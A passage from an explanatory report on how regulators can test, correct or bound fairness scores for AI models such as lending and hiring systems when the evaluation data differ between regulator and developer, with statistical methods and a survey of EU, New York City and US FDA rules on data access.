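The regulator should therefore test whether the compliance score differs by more than it is willing to tolerate. One approach allows for a tolerance in the distance between the datasets. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, start from the assumption that the distance is at most ε and look for evidence that it is larger. They suggest taking ε from a pair of datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable. The shuffling procedure no longer works, because it simulates no difference at all while the assumption permits a small one. They instead calculate the threshold from the approximate normal distribution of their estimate, a rescaled form of MMD:

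threshold = ε + 1.645 × (estimated standard deviation)/√m

for m records a side and a 5 per cent error rate.

This approach has two drawbacks for a regulator. It still measures the distance between datasets, when the regulator could run the model on both and compare the scores directly. It also treats datasets as close by default. Zhou and colleagues say that a pair that does not exceed the threshold should count as within tolerance, but with very few records, that result may only mean there was too little evidence to detect a difference.

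An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the scores differ by at least the tolerance until the data show otherwise:

1. Before seeing either score, fix the measure, the tolerance Δ and the version of the model.
2. Run the model on both datasets and calculate d, the regulator's score minus the developer's.
3. Calculate the standard error of d and the 90 per cent interval, d ± 1.645 × standard error.
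4. If the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ, treat the scores as equivalent. If the whole interval lies beyond Δ in either direction, treat the mismatch as material. Otherwise, collect more data.

A 90 per cent interval leaves 5 per cent on each side, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most about 5 per cent. For the parity gap, the squared standard error is the sum of r(1 − r)/n over the four approval rates r, one for each group in each dataset, where n is the number of people used to calculate each rate. The signed gap (group A's rate minus group B's) is the best one to use because chance differences do not inflate it.

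Here is how the test would work for the urban and rural model, if the groups are equal in size, the tolerance is 3 points, and the measured rates match the true ones:

| Regulator's urban share | Records a side | Difference in gap | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 1,000 | 0.6 points | −6.4 to 7.6 | Unsettled |
| 87% | 20,000 | 0.6 points | −1.0 to 2.2 | Equivalent |
| 40% | 1,000 | 10 points | 2.9 to 17.1 | Unsettled, narrowly |
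| 40% | 20,000 | 10 points | 8.4 to 11.6 | Material mismatch |

The first row shows that the better question takes more data to answer. A thousand records on each side were enough to detect a 3-point difference in the urban share, but they are far too few to show that the parity gaps are within 3 points of each other. A regulator with a small sample will often get the result "unsettled", which accurately describes what it knows.

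The tolerance should depend on how close the developer's score is to the limit. If the rule allows a gap of 10 points and the developer reports 6, an increase of less than 4 points cannot change the verdict, so a tolerance of 3 is reasonable. If the developer reports 9, a tolerance of 3 is too large, because an increase of 2 points would break the limit. The regulator can publish a formula for the tolerance in advance, such as three quarters of the distance to the limit.

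*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out similar precautions for deciding whether an AI agent should adopt a change to itself. It requires setting the margins first, keeping the candidate version fixed during the test, and using fresh data for each new version. Its comparisons can be more precise than a regulator's with the same number of cases, because both versions attempt the same tasks and much of the chance variation cancels out. A regulator comparing datasets has one model and two different sets of people, so the chance variation doesn't cancel out in this way.

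Equivalence does not show that either dataset represents the target population, or that the developer chose its records fairly.

### When the developer shares nothing

Without the developer's data, a regulator can't run any of these two-sample tests on the datasets. It may still be able to query the model, however, and *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) shows that the model's answers can reveal whether a group was under-represented in the *training* data.

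Their method relies on overfitting, which is the tendency of a model to be more accurate on cases close to those it trained on. A model trained only on men will tend to do better on men, and worse on women, than a model trained on a balanced sample. The two effects nearly cancel in the overall accuracy, so the auditor looks at each group separately:

1. The auditor takes a public reference population, such as one with equal numbers of men and women, and trains two models on separate samples from it. One stands in for the developer's model and the other is a comparison model.
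2. The auditor queries both models on cases with known answers, and trains a simple classifier to tell the models apart by their average accuracy on a batch of queries.
3. The auditor records how much better this classifier does on one group's cases than on the other's. Repeating the first three steps many times shows how large that difference can be by chance.
4. The auditor puts the developer's real model in place of the stand-in and measures the difference again. If it exceeds 90 per cent of the chance results, the auditor concludes that the group was under-represented.

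Juarez and colleagues report an AUC of 80 to 100 per cent for telling models trained on skewed data from models trained on balanced data. But those results are for training data from which the group was entirely absent. The method weakens quickly when some members of the group are present, as two of their experiments show:

| Larger group's share of training data | AUC, drug dosing | AUC, income prediction | Skewed income models detected |
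|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| 90% | 92% | 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 63% | 71% | 41% |
| 70% | 58% | 59% | 24% |
| 60% | 49% | 50% | 15% |

In the last column, the audit is allowed to raise false alarms for 10 per cent of balanced models. If women made up a fifth of the training data instead of half, the audit would miss the imbalance about three times in five.

A simpler audit would flag any model that is much less accurate for one group. It fails badly on the income data, where even models trained mostly on men were often more accurate for women. Juarez and colleagues conclude that it is inadequate except in trivial cases. But on one set of face photographs, it had an AUC of nearly 100 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for their own method.

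Juarez and colleagues also assume that the auditor knows the developer's learning algorithm and its settings, the size of the training set, and the reference population. The exact size matters least. In one experiment, the AUC was still 98 per cent when the auditor had an eighth as much data. The algorithm matters more. Across seven algorithms tested on income data with a shift by sex, the AUC ranged from 43 per cent for a decision tree to 89 per cent for gradient boosting, which combines many small trees. The approach looks impractical for a large language model, since a regulator would have to train comparable models from scratch without knowing the developer's data or methods.

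Later work mostly treats this kind of inference as a privacy attack. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) gives the example of an insurer that queries a hospital's sepsis model. Differences in the model's accuracy by age and race could reveal whether it was trained mainly on intensive-care patients or on emergency patients, who tend to be younger and more diverse. The paper proposes fine-tuning the model for fairness as a defence. Developers who do this may also remove some of the signal that an outside auditor would use.

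Neither line of work solves the regulator's original problem, which concerns evaluation data. Queries can reveal traces of a model's training data because those data shaped the model, but they cannot reveal data that the developer used only after training. Evidence about the training data is indirectly useful if the developer split one dataset into training and test parts, as is common, because a group missing from one part is probably missing from the other. That inference doesn't hold if the two datasets come from different sources. A lender could, for example, train on a broad national file and test on last year's applicants.

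A developer that keeps its records private could still publish the size of each group and its model's approval rate for that group. With two groups, these four numbers are all that the equivalence test for the parity gap needs from the developer. The regulator could then test whether the two datasets give materially different gaps, but it would not learn which people caused any difference and would have to trust that the developer's numbers were accurate.

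## If the data differ, can the score be corrected?

A regulator can often correct for a different mix of cases by counting some records more than others. This is *importance weighting*. Each record's weight is the ratio of two probabilities, or of two densities for continuous features such as income:

w(x) = (probability of case x in the target population) / (probability of case x in the available data)

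In the urban and rural example, urban applicants make up 40 per cent of the regulator's data and 90 per cent of the developer's. To estimate the score for the developer's applicants from its own records, the regulator gives each urban record a weight of 0.90/0.40 = 2.25 and each rural record a weight of 0.10/0.60 = 0.167. The approval rates become:

- Group A: (0.40 × 2.25 × 0.70) + (0.60 × 0.167 × 0.60) = 0.69
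- Group B: (0.40 × 2.25 × 0.66) + (0.60 × 0.167 × 0.36) = 0.63

The correction raises the disparate impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.91, which is the developer's figure. For this, the regulator needs only each group's urban share from the developer, not individual records. If the groups had different urban shares, the regulator would calculate separate weights for each group.

The correction works here because urban members of group B have the same approval rate in both populations, as do the other three types of applicant. An urban or rural label would not be enough if the developer's rural applicants were richer than the regulator's. Weighting by group membership and every input to the model solves this problem for approval rates, because the model makes the same decision whenever the inputs are the same. Correcting accuracy and error rates also requires assuming covariate shift, which means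 that outcomes depend on the recorded features in the same way in both populations.

### Estimating the weights

With two types of applicant, the regulator can calculate the weights by counting. With dozens of features, hardly any two records match, so it needs a model of the ratio. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, describe a common method, which uses the same kind of classifier as a two-sample test:

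1. Pool equal numbers of records from the available data and the target population.
2. Train a classifier to estimate c(x), the probability that a record with features x came from the target population.
3. Give each available record the weight c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

With 1,000 records from each side, the pool contains 900 urban applicants from the developer and 400 from the regulator. The classifier should therefore give an urban applicant a probability of 900/1,300 = 0.692 of coming from the developer's data. The odds are 0.692/0.308 = 2.25, the same value as before.

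Another method, kernel mean matching, chooses weights that make the weighted data resemble the target data, without estimating either distribution. In one simulation in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026), it cut the average error from 0.163 to 0.046. Weighting by the true ratio left an error of 0.065, probably because some of those weights are very large and let a few records dominate the result.

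### The cost in effective sample size

Unequal weights make a score less precise. The usual measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the regulator's data, the effective sample size is 1/(0.40 × 2.25² + 0.60 × 0.167²) = 0.49 of the nominal size, so 1,000 weighted records give about as much precision as 490 unweighted ones. If each group has 500 records, the 95 per cent interval for the corrected ratio is roughly 0.80 to 1.03. A fresh sample of 1,000 from the developer's population would give an interval of about 0.83 to 0.99. The corrected score is right on average, but it no longer clears the pass mark of 0.8 comfortably, because its interval extends down to about that mark.

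Real data can require far more extreme weights. *Early Assessment Submission and Subsequent Course Outcome* (2026) weighted the records of 1,820 students so that those who had submitted an early assessment would resemble those who had not. The largest weight was nearly 39, and the effective sample size fell to about 510. Even after weighting, the proportion of women differed between the two groups by more than the study's guideline allowed.

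A partial correction limits the loss. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which trades some of the correction for stability. In the lending example, taking the square root of the weights would keep 71 per cent of the sample and give a ratio of 0.85. This may be a reasonable compromise when training a model, but in an audit it gives the score for a population that is 71 per cent urban, which is not the population either side wanted to evaluate.

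A large effective sample does not show that the correction worked. In simulations in *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026), one set of weights kept an effective sample of 644 as the two populations grew more different, while another set's fell to 134. But the first set produced four to seven times as much bias, and its confidence intervals eventually contained the true value only about 58 per cent of the time. Its weights had stayed nearly equal because the model used to calculate them did not capture the difference between the populations.

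### What weighting cannot fix

Weighting cannot make up for **cases absent from the data**. If the regulator's data include no rural applicants, there are no rural cases to weight. Adil and Błasiok note that when two populations have no cases in common, the target average cannot be estimated even if both distributions are known exactly.

The regulator can still calculate how much the missing cases could matter. Suppose it has data only on urban applicants, and the target population is 90 per cent urban. Group B's overall approval rate must then be between 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.594, if the model refuses all the group's rural applicants, and 0.694, if it approves them all. Group A's must be between 0.63 and 0.73. The ratio is therefore at least 0.594/0.73 = 0.81, so the model passes however it treats rural applicants. If the target population is only 40 per cent urban, the ratio could be as low as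 0.30, so the urban data alone don't show whether the model passes.

**Unrecorded differences** are harder to notice. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used two projects in which laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments on different participants, in 680 studies at 65 sites. They tried to predict each site's result from another's after adjusting for recorded traits such as age, education and political views. Their prediction intervals still missed the actual result too often, even though the laboratories had followed the same procedures.

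A large sample does not ensure an accurate estimate either. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccine uptake in India in 2021 with official records. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, had an average error of 37 per cent after weighting. A smaller survey with a designed sample of about 2,700 had an average error of 14 per cent.

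More encouragingly, Jin and colleagues also found that, on a standardised scale, the unrecorded difference between two sites was often no larger than the recorded one. Intervals widened on that assumption contained the other site's result about as often as they should, and were much narrower than worst-case intervals. A regulator could use the same reasoning to put a range around a corrected score. But Jin and colleagues limit their finding to settings where people try to keep conditions the same and nobody is deliberately influencing the result, so relying on it would be unsafe if a developer had chosen which records to share.

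Weighting also doesn't correct for **different labels**. Dutta and colleagues measured different AUCs on the same patients depending on how sepsis was defined. Because the patients were identical, every weight would be 1 and the AUCs would stay the same after weighting.

A regulator can check for the last two problems by comparing similar cases in the two datasets. If urban members of group B have an approval rate of 66 per cent in the regulator's data and 58 per cent in the developer's, and chance cannot explain the gap, weighting by area will not reconcile the two scores. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) generalises this comparison by dividing a fall in performance into two parts. The first is due to a changed mix of cases, and the second to a changed relation between features and outcomes, measured only on the kinds of cases found in both datasets. If the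 second part is large, the regulator probably needs new labels.

### Which population should the weights represent?

The regulator could instead weight the developer's data to match its own, which would lower the ratio from 0.91 to 0.75. Both calculations are correct, so the choice between them depends on which population the rule protects. That is a legal or policy decision, and the regulator should make it before anyone sees the scores.

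One answer is to report the score for several populations. The next table adds a third, invented population of people who might apply in future:

| Target population | Urban share | Ratio | Effective size of regulator's 1,000 records | Effective size of developer's 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's applicants | 90% | 0.91 | 490 | 1,000 |
| People who might apply | 70% | 0.85 | 727 | 692 |
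| Regulator's sample | 40% | 0.75 | 1,000 | 265 |

The developer's data lose the most in the last row because they contain only 100 rural applicants, each with a weight of 6. If approval rates within each type of applicant are the same in both datasets, the regulator can also pool the records. The combined 2,000 records would have an effective size of about 1,980 for the middle population.

In one study of driverless cars, the choice of comparison made little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the study, which covered insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Claims for property damage were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers overall, and 86 per cent lower than for human drivers of the latest vehicles. For bodily injury, the figures were 92 and 90 per cent. The main finding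 is therefore the same with either comparison, whereas in the lending example the choice determines whether the model passes.

The choice of weighting method can also unintentionally change which population the results describe. In the study of early assessments, a second weighting scheme balanced the two groups of students almost perfectly and kept an effective sample of 650. It did this by giving the most weight to students who could plausibly have been in either group, so its results describe those students and not the whole class.

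### When group membership is in another dataset

Weighting works only if each record contains both the model's inputs and the person's group. When a bank's file lacks ethnicity and a census lacks savings, the regulator can instead calculate the range of parity gaps consistent with both datasets, as Ramineni and colleagues did.

Ramineni and colleagues' method is easiest to follow with three yes-or-no variables. Savings, occupation and ethnicity then have eight possible combinations, each with an unknown probability. The two files provide six independent equations, so two of the probabilities can still vary. The researchers try 100 values of each, discard combinations that would make any probability negative, and calculate the gap for the rest. If the files differ on how common each occupation is, the researchers keep the census figures and use the bank's data only for the share of people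 with savings within each occupation.

The range of possible ratios depends on how tightly the files constrain each group's approval rate. Suppose an occupation has 100 people, half from each group, and the model approves 95 of them. Even if all five people refused belong to one group, that group's approval rate is 90 per cent, so the ratio must be at least 0.90. If the model approves only 50 people, they could all belong to one group, so the ratio could be anything from 0 to 1.

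That is why the simulated ranges were wide on average, while the two partial files from *Adult* were enough to reach a verdict. The main practical limit is that each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of unknown probabilities. Ramineni and colleagues tested the full method with only three such variables.

### When labels are scarce

A regulator may have plenty of records from the right population but know the true outcome for only a few. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, audited a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries. Clinicians' labels were available for 872 patients, and another 28,766 patients had no label. The method has three steps:

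1. Within each racial group, use the labelled patients to predict depression from the model's score and details such as age, sex and insurance.
2. Apply that prediction to the unlabelled patients.
3. Calculate each group's error rates from the predicted outcomes.

The audit can work even if the predictions are not very accurate. Gao and Gronsbell fit the predictions so that their errors average out to zero both among the patients the model flags and among those it does not. This keeps the estimated error rates from being systematically too high or too low in large samples. The variance of the estimated gaps between white and non-white patients fell by at least 43.5 per cent, so the 872 labels gave as much precision as about 1,540 would have without the predictions. None of the gaps was statistically significant.

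A less careful method can produce narrow confidence intervals that miss the true value. In one of their simulations, an older technique assumed a relation between scores and outcomes that did not hold. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true gap about 70 per cent of the time with 400 labels, but less than 40 per cent of the time with 1,000, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value.

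Gao and Gronsbell's method does not correct a data mismatch by itself, because it requires the labelled patients to be a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones, overall or within each group. If doctors had labelled only the clearest cases, the auditor would need to weight those cases before using the method. The method is most useful when a regulator already has unlabelled records from the target population and wants to limit the cost of labelling them.

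### Recalibrating the pass mark

Jafta and colleagues leave the score alone and set a separate pass mark for each city, instead of borrowing one. Their procedure has four main steps:

1. Before seeing any outcomes, the regulator declares which features make people comparable and how much geographical variation a fair system may show.
2. The auditor fits a model of fair outcomes to the city, using merit and a smooth map but leaving out where the protected group lives.
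3. The auditor uses this model to generate 499 artificial sets of outcomes for the same residents, and calculates the unfairness score for each.
4. The audit flags the real system if its score is high enough to put it in the top 5 per cent.

Jafta and colleagues compared this with a borrowed pass mark in cities where outcomes clustered for innocent reasons:

| What the auditor knew | Pass mark | Fair systems flagged | Unfair systems flagged |
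|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of merit and local make-up | Borrowed | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| | Recalibrated | 3.4% | 22.4% |
| True merit and local make-up | Borrowed | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| | Recalibrated | 6.2% | 43.8% |

Recalibration only slightly reduced how many unfair systems the audit detected in the realistic case, where the auditor had to estimate merit and local make-up. But the audit in that case was already weak. It misses almost four in five unfair systems, so passing it is poor evidence that a system is fair.

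The audit's result also depends heavily on what the regulator declares in the first step. In a version where the auditor knew the true merit and make-up, the audit caught 46.6 per cent of unfair systems when the declaration allowed variation on a 3 × 3 grid, but only 14.6 per cent with a finer 5 × 5 grid. With a more detailed map, discrimination that follows the same neighbourhoods can pass as allowed variation. Jafta and colleagues recommend also reporting the verdict under coarser and finer declarations, so that readers can see whether it depends on the choice.

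### When a data difference looks like a privacy violation

An uncorrected difference in the data can badly mislead, for example, a privacy audit that tests whether a model reveals which records were in its training data. The auditor takes some records from the training data (members) and some from outside it (non-members), and checks whether the model's responses distinguish the two groups.

The test assumes that the two sets are otherwise alike. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023. Anyone could tell them apart by vocabulary and topic, so a naive audit would find a privacy violation even if the model's output were a constant unrelated to its training data.

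In *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this error. They express leakage as a number μ, where 0 means none. If a record is equally likely to have been in the training data or not, an attacker guessing which is true could be right at most 65 per cent of the time at μ = 0.76 and at most 77 per cent at μ = 1.51.

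For a model trained on a standard set of small photographs, an audit with matching non-members showed leakage of at least 0.76. When the non-members were heavily brightened photographs, the same audit showed at least 1.51 for the same model. If a regulator had set a limit of 1, the model would have failed because the auditor's photographs had been brightened. With non-members from a broader image collection, the uncorrected figure was 2.00.

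Yang and colleagues correct the audit in two stages. They first learn how the model's responses vary with the content of the non-members, and predict from this how it would respond to non-members resembling the training data. They then test the method by predicting from one part of the non-member data to another, where they can check the answer, and subtract an allowance for the errors they find. The corrected figures were 0.42 for the brightened photographs and 0.59 for the broader collection.

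The correction tends to understate leakage, which favors the developer. With a limit of 0.5, an audit on the matching data would have found a violation, with a score of 0.76, but the corrected audit of the brightened photographs would have missed it. The correction also lowers the score when the data don't differ. The earlier corrections by Cebere and colleagues are even more conservative when the two datasets have little in common, and in Yang and colleagues' tests they often found almost no leakage. A regulator should therefore give a corrected score above the limit much more weight than one below it.

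### Correct, report a range or collect new data

The choice depends on why the data differ and whether the uncertainty could change the verdict. A regulator could proceed as follows:

1. **Name the target population.** If people disagree about it, calculate the score for each candidate. If the verdict is the same for all of them, the disagreement doesn't need settling.
2. **Correct the score** if the data contain every important type of case, both sides define outcomes in the same way, and results within each type of case agree. The interval around the corrected score, based on the effective sample size, should lie entirely on one side of the pass mark.
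3. **Report a range** if a small part of the target population is missing, group membership is in another file, or unrecorded differences seem likely but limited. If the whole range is on one side of the pass mark, it is enough for a verdict.
4. **Collect new data** if the range includes the pass mark, an important type of case is absent, or the two sides' labels mean different things. The new records should be a random sample of the target population, or of the part of it that is missing.

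A regulator need not spend much on new data if it collects cases from groups that are underrepresented in the developer's data. The developer's 1,000 records have an effective size of only 265 for a population that is 40 per cent urban. Adding 500 records with the same mix would raise the effective size to about 400, whereas adding 500 records from rural applicants would raise it to nearly 1,300.

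## Whose data does the law require, and what can a regulator demand?

To test or correct a score, a regulator needs a target population and enough of the developer's data. Laws vary widely on both. None of the five sets of rules below limits how far a regulator's evaluation data may differ from a developer's.

| Rules | Whose data produce the result | Who can see the data | If the data are unrepresentative |
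|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The developer's | National authorities | The developer breaks the law, but only from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission's own tests | The Commission and its experts | No specific rule |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform's records | Regulators and approved researchers | No specific rule |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The employer's, other employers' or test data | The auditor (the public sees a summary) | No penalty for the mismatch itself |
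| US medical-device rules | The manufacturer's | The regulator's reviewers | The regulator can ask for more data or refuse the device |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is strictest about "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit, education and policing, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

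The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to use training, validation and testing data that are "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people the developer intends the system to assess, and must reflect the particular place and setting where it is meant to be used. Developers must also identify gaps in the data and ways to fill them.

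For the lender in the first section, the target population is therefore the people it means to lend to, rather than all adults or its past applicants. But the developer defines the intended purpose, so it has some control over the population against which an authority will judge its data. deVadoss's simulation showed how much a developer could gain from that kind of control if nobody compared its declaration with actual use.

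Article 10 gives no number for "sufficiently representative", but it does allow a combination of datasets to meet the standard. Suppose the lender has 1,000 records, 90 per cent of them urban, and expects 40 per cent of its future applicants to be urban. Adding 1,250 rural records from another source would give the combined file the right mix (900 urban records out of 2,250). However, the article doesn't say that all the combined records must be test data. A developer might argue that rural records in its training set make up for the lack of them in its test set, but its test score would still describe mostly urban applicants.

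The duty also falls only on the developer. Nothing in Article 10 requires an authority that runs its own test to use representative data.

### What the authorities can see

The European Commission's *Article 74* requires developers to give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets, where this is relevant and necessary for the authorities' work. These authorities are the national bodies that check products on sale. For a bank's lending model, the authority would normally be the national financial supervisor.

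An authority with the full test dataset could run the two-sample tests described earlier, compare approval rates among similar applicants and recalculate the score. Source code is harder to get, because the authority must show that it needs the code to assess compliance, and that it has exhausted tests based on the developer's data and documents or that those tests have proved insufficient.

The authority's access covers datasets used to develop the system, which may not include data on the people it later assesses. If a software company sells a lending model to a bank, the bank holds the records of real applicants. The authority would have to get those records through its other powers, such as those in general product-safety law.

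The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives wider powers to the European Commission's AI Office. The office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within the largest online platforms. It can inspect premises, copy data in any medium and order a company to keep records. A company that refuses an inspection or an information request made by formal decision can face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover.

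Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law ask the market surveillance authority for information or documents, and the authority can then ask the developer or the organisation using the system. The bodies also keep any separate power they have to ask a company directly.

### The power to look came before the duty

Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but Article 10 does not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, and the first delay was mainly because technical standards were late. The provisions that define high-risk systems start on the same new dates, so the power to demand those systems' datasets probably has little practical effect in December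 2026.

Many systems will be exempt from the duty for longer. If a developer puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption depends on the system's design, not on the people it assesses. If a lender moved its applications online and kept the same model, Article 10 might still not apply, even if the applicants had changed completely.

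### General-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, are almost the reverse. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office run its own evaluations when other information is insufficient to assess compliance, or when investigating risks that could affect the whole Union. These enforcement powers also began on 2 August 2026.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the machines that host it, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose constraints that would seriously impede the evaluation. This access should help the Commission separate the effect of the test set-up from the effect of the tasks, because it could run the model with and without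 particular safeguards or tools.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging during the evaluation. Without logs, the developer can't train its next model on the prompts, so the Commission could reuse a secret test.

Article 92 and the implementing regulation cover access to the model. Neither explicitly grants access to the developer's evaluation data or records of real use, although the AI Office can request information separately and discuss internal testing with the developer. An evaluator could therefore have the model's weights and still not know what share of its users ask about medicines. Neither text specifies whose use of a model the Commission's test should represent.

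### Records held by online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, goes further towards requiring access to data on real use. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. VBB's *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA* (2025) explains that Article 40 requires these companies to give regulators the data needed to supervise them. "Vetted" researchers, who are approved by a national regulator, can also request unpublished data to study risks to society in the EU.

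*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* distinguishes this from a simpler route for data already visible on a platform. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, researchers can request public data directly from the company and should check whether it would be enough before they apply for more.

Public data are often a poor substitute for a company's internal data in an audit. Suppose researchers want to know whether a platform wrongly removes posts in a minority dialect more often than other posts. The posts still online don't include the removed ones, so researchers can't use them to calculate the rate of wrongful removals.

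The Commission published detailed rules for the vetted route in July 2025, covering the procedure, data formats and documentation (European Commission (2025)). The rules took effect on 29 October 2025. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* reports that researchers had made almost 50 requests by May 2026 and that none had yet received any data, according to a Commission official (Brandstätter (2026)). The official thought the process was improving, but the route was of no use to auditors in its first seven months because it had produced no data.

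The meaning of "data" is also disputed. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the 2025 rules define the word, and argues that platforms interpret it narrowly, as aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. If a platform supplied only group totals, for example, an auditor could compare parity gaps but could not reweight the records.

In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. This could eventually let regulators and researchers obtain records of how people use a language model. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls this classification odd and explains that the law has no separate category for very large AI services. OpenAI might therefore argue that the listing covers only searches and not, for example,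 conversations about a user's health.

Even if the Commission obtained those records, it might not be allowed to use them in an AI Act evaluation. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission could therefore hold both a model's test results and data on its users, but need the developer's permission to compare them.

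### A ratio from another firm's applicants

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates disparate impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

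The city's rules, which it has enforced since July 2023, allow three sources of data:

- **The employer's own records** of how the tool treated its candidates.
- **Records pooled from several employers.** An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool.
- **Test data**, if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The summary must then explain why the auditor didn't use real records and where the test data came from.

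An employer new to a tool can therefore publish a ratio based entirely on other firms' applicants, and one that contributed records can publish a ratio very different from its own. Suppose an audit pools data on 5,000 men and 5,000 women, including 100 of each from one employer. The tool selected 20 of that employer's men and 12 of its women, a ratio of 0.60. At the other firms it selected 20 per cent of the men and 19 per cent of the women. The pooled ratio is 0.94, and the employer can publish that figure because the rules set no minimum contribution.

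The auditor can also leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, although the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. This avoids ratios that depend on a few people. But a group's share depends on whose data the auditor used, so an audit that pools employers' data could leave a group out of the ratios even if it makes up a tenth of one employer's applicants.

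Test data may be used to answer a different question. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) use Local Law 144 as one reference point for testing language models in hiring. They wrote artificial profiles and tested each under six different names suggesting different races and genders, keeping the qualifications the same. They recorded 7,909 decisions by four models across hiring, lending and medical triage. The names affected scores in four of the hiring tests, but only by 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated runs, and profiles with names suggesting white men scored lowest.

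Testing on matched profiles is a good way to find out whether a model reacts to a name. It can't estimate the ratio among an employer's real applicants, because it removes the differences between their qualifications. The lender's income rule would score 1.0 on matched profiles, compared with 0.70 on the regulator's national sample.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the result but sets no minimum ratio, so a low ratio does not breach it, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency had received only two complaints in two years. These figures concern whether employers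 published audits and notices, so they don't show how often a published ratio misdescribed an employer's own applicants.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale, pays more attention to the test population. In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued principles for machine learning in medical devices that call for clinical data that represent the intended patients and test data that are independent of the training data. For the riskiest devices, FDA regulations allow approval based solely on foreign clinical data only if those data apply to the US population and US medical practice. Including medical practice makes sense given the sepsis studies, where scores could depend on when doctors ordered tests as well as on who the patients were.

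The manufacturer still normally supplies the data, and one risk is that it will tune its product to the test. The FDA's guidance on software that helps radiologists find abnormalities, first issued in 2012, addresses this risk. Under the guidance, a manufacturer that wants to reuse test images should draw them at random from a larger and growing collection, limit how often it uses each image, and keep them away from the people who develop the algorithm. Only summary results should leave the assessment team. These precautions make tuning harder, but they don't correct for an unrepresentative collection.

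### Limits on race and health data

Data-protection law can prevent an auditor from calculating a fairness score. In the EU, race, ethnicity, health and religion are among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only in limited circumstances. Sex and age are not on the list, so a lender can check its approval rates for women more easily than for an ethnic minority.

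The Omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets developers use special categories to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. It already applies, so developers can check for bias before Article 10 takes effect. It also extends to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk, though it doesn't oblige those organisations to check for bias. Three of its conditions matter particularly for audits:

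- The developer must be unable to do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic (artificially generated) or anonymised data.
- Other parties must not receive the data or have access to them.
- The developer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

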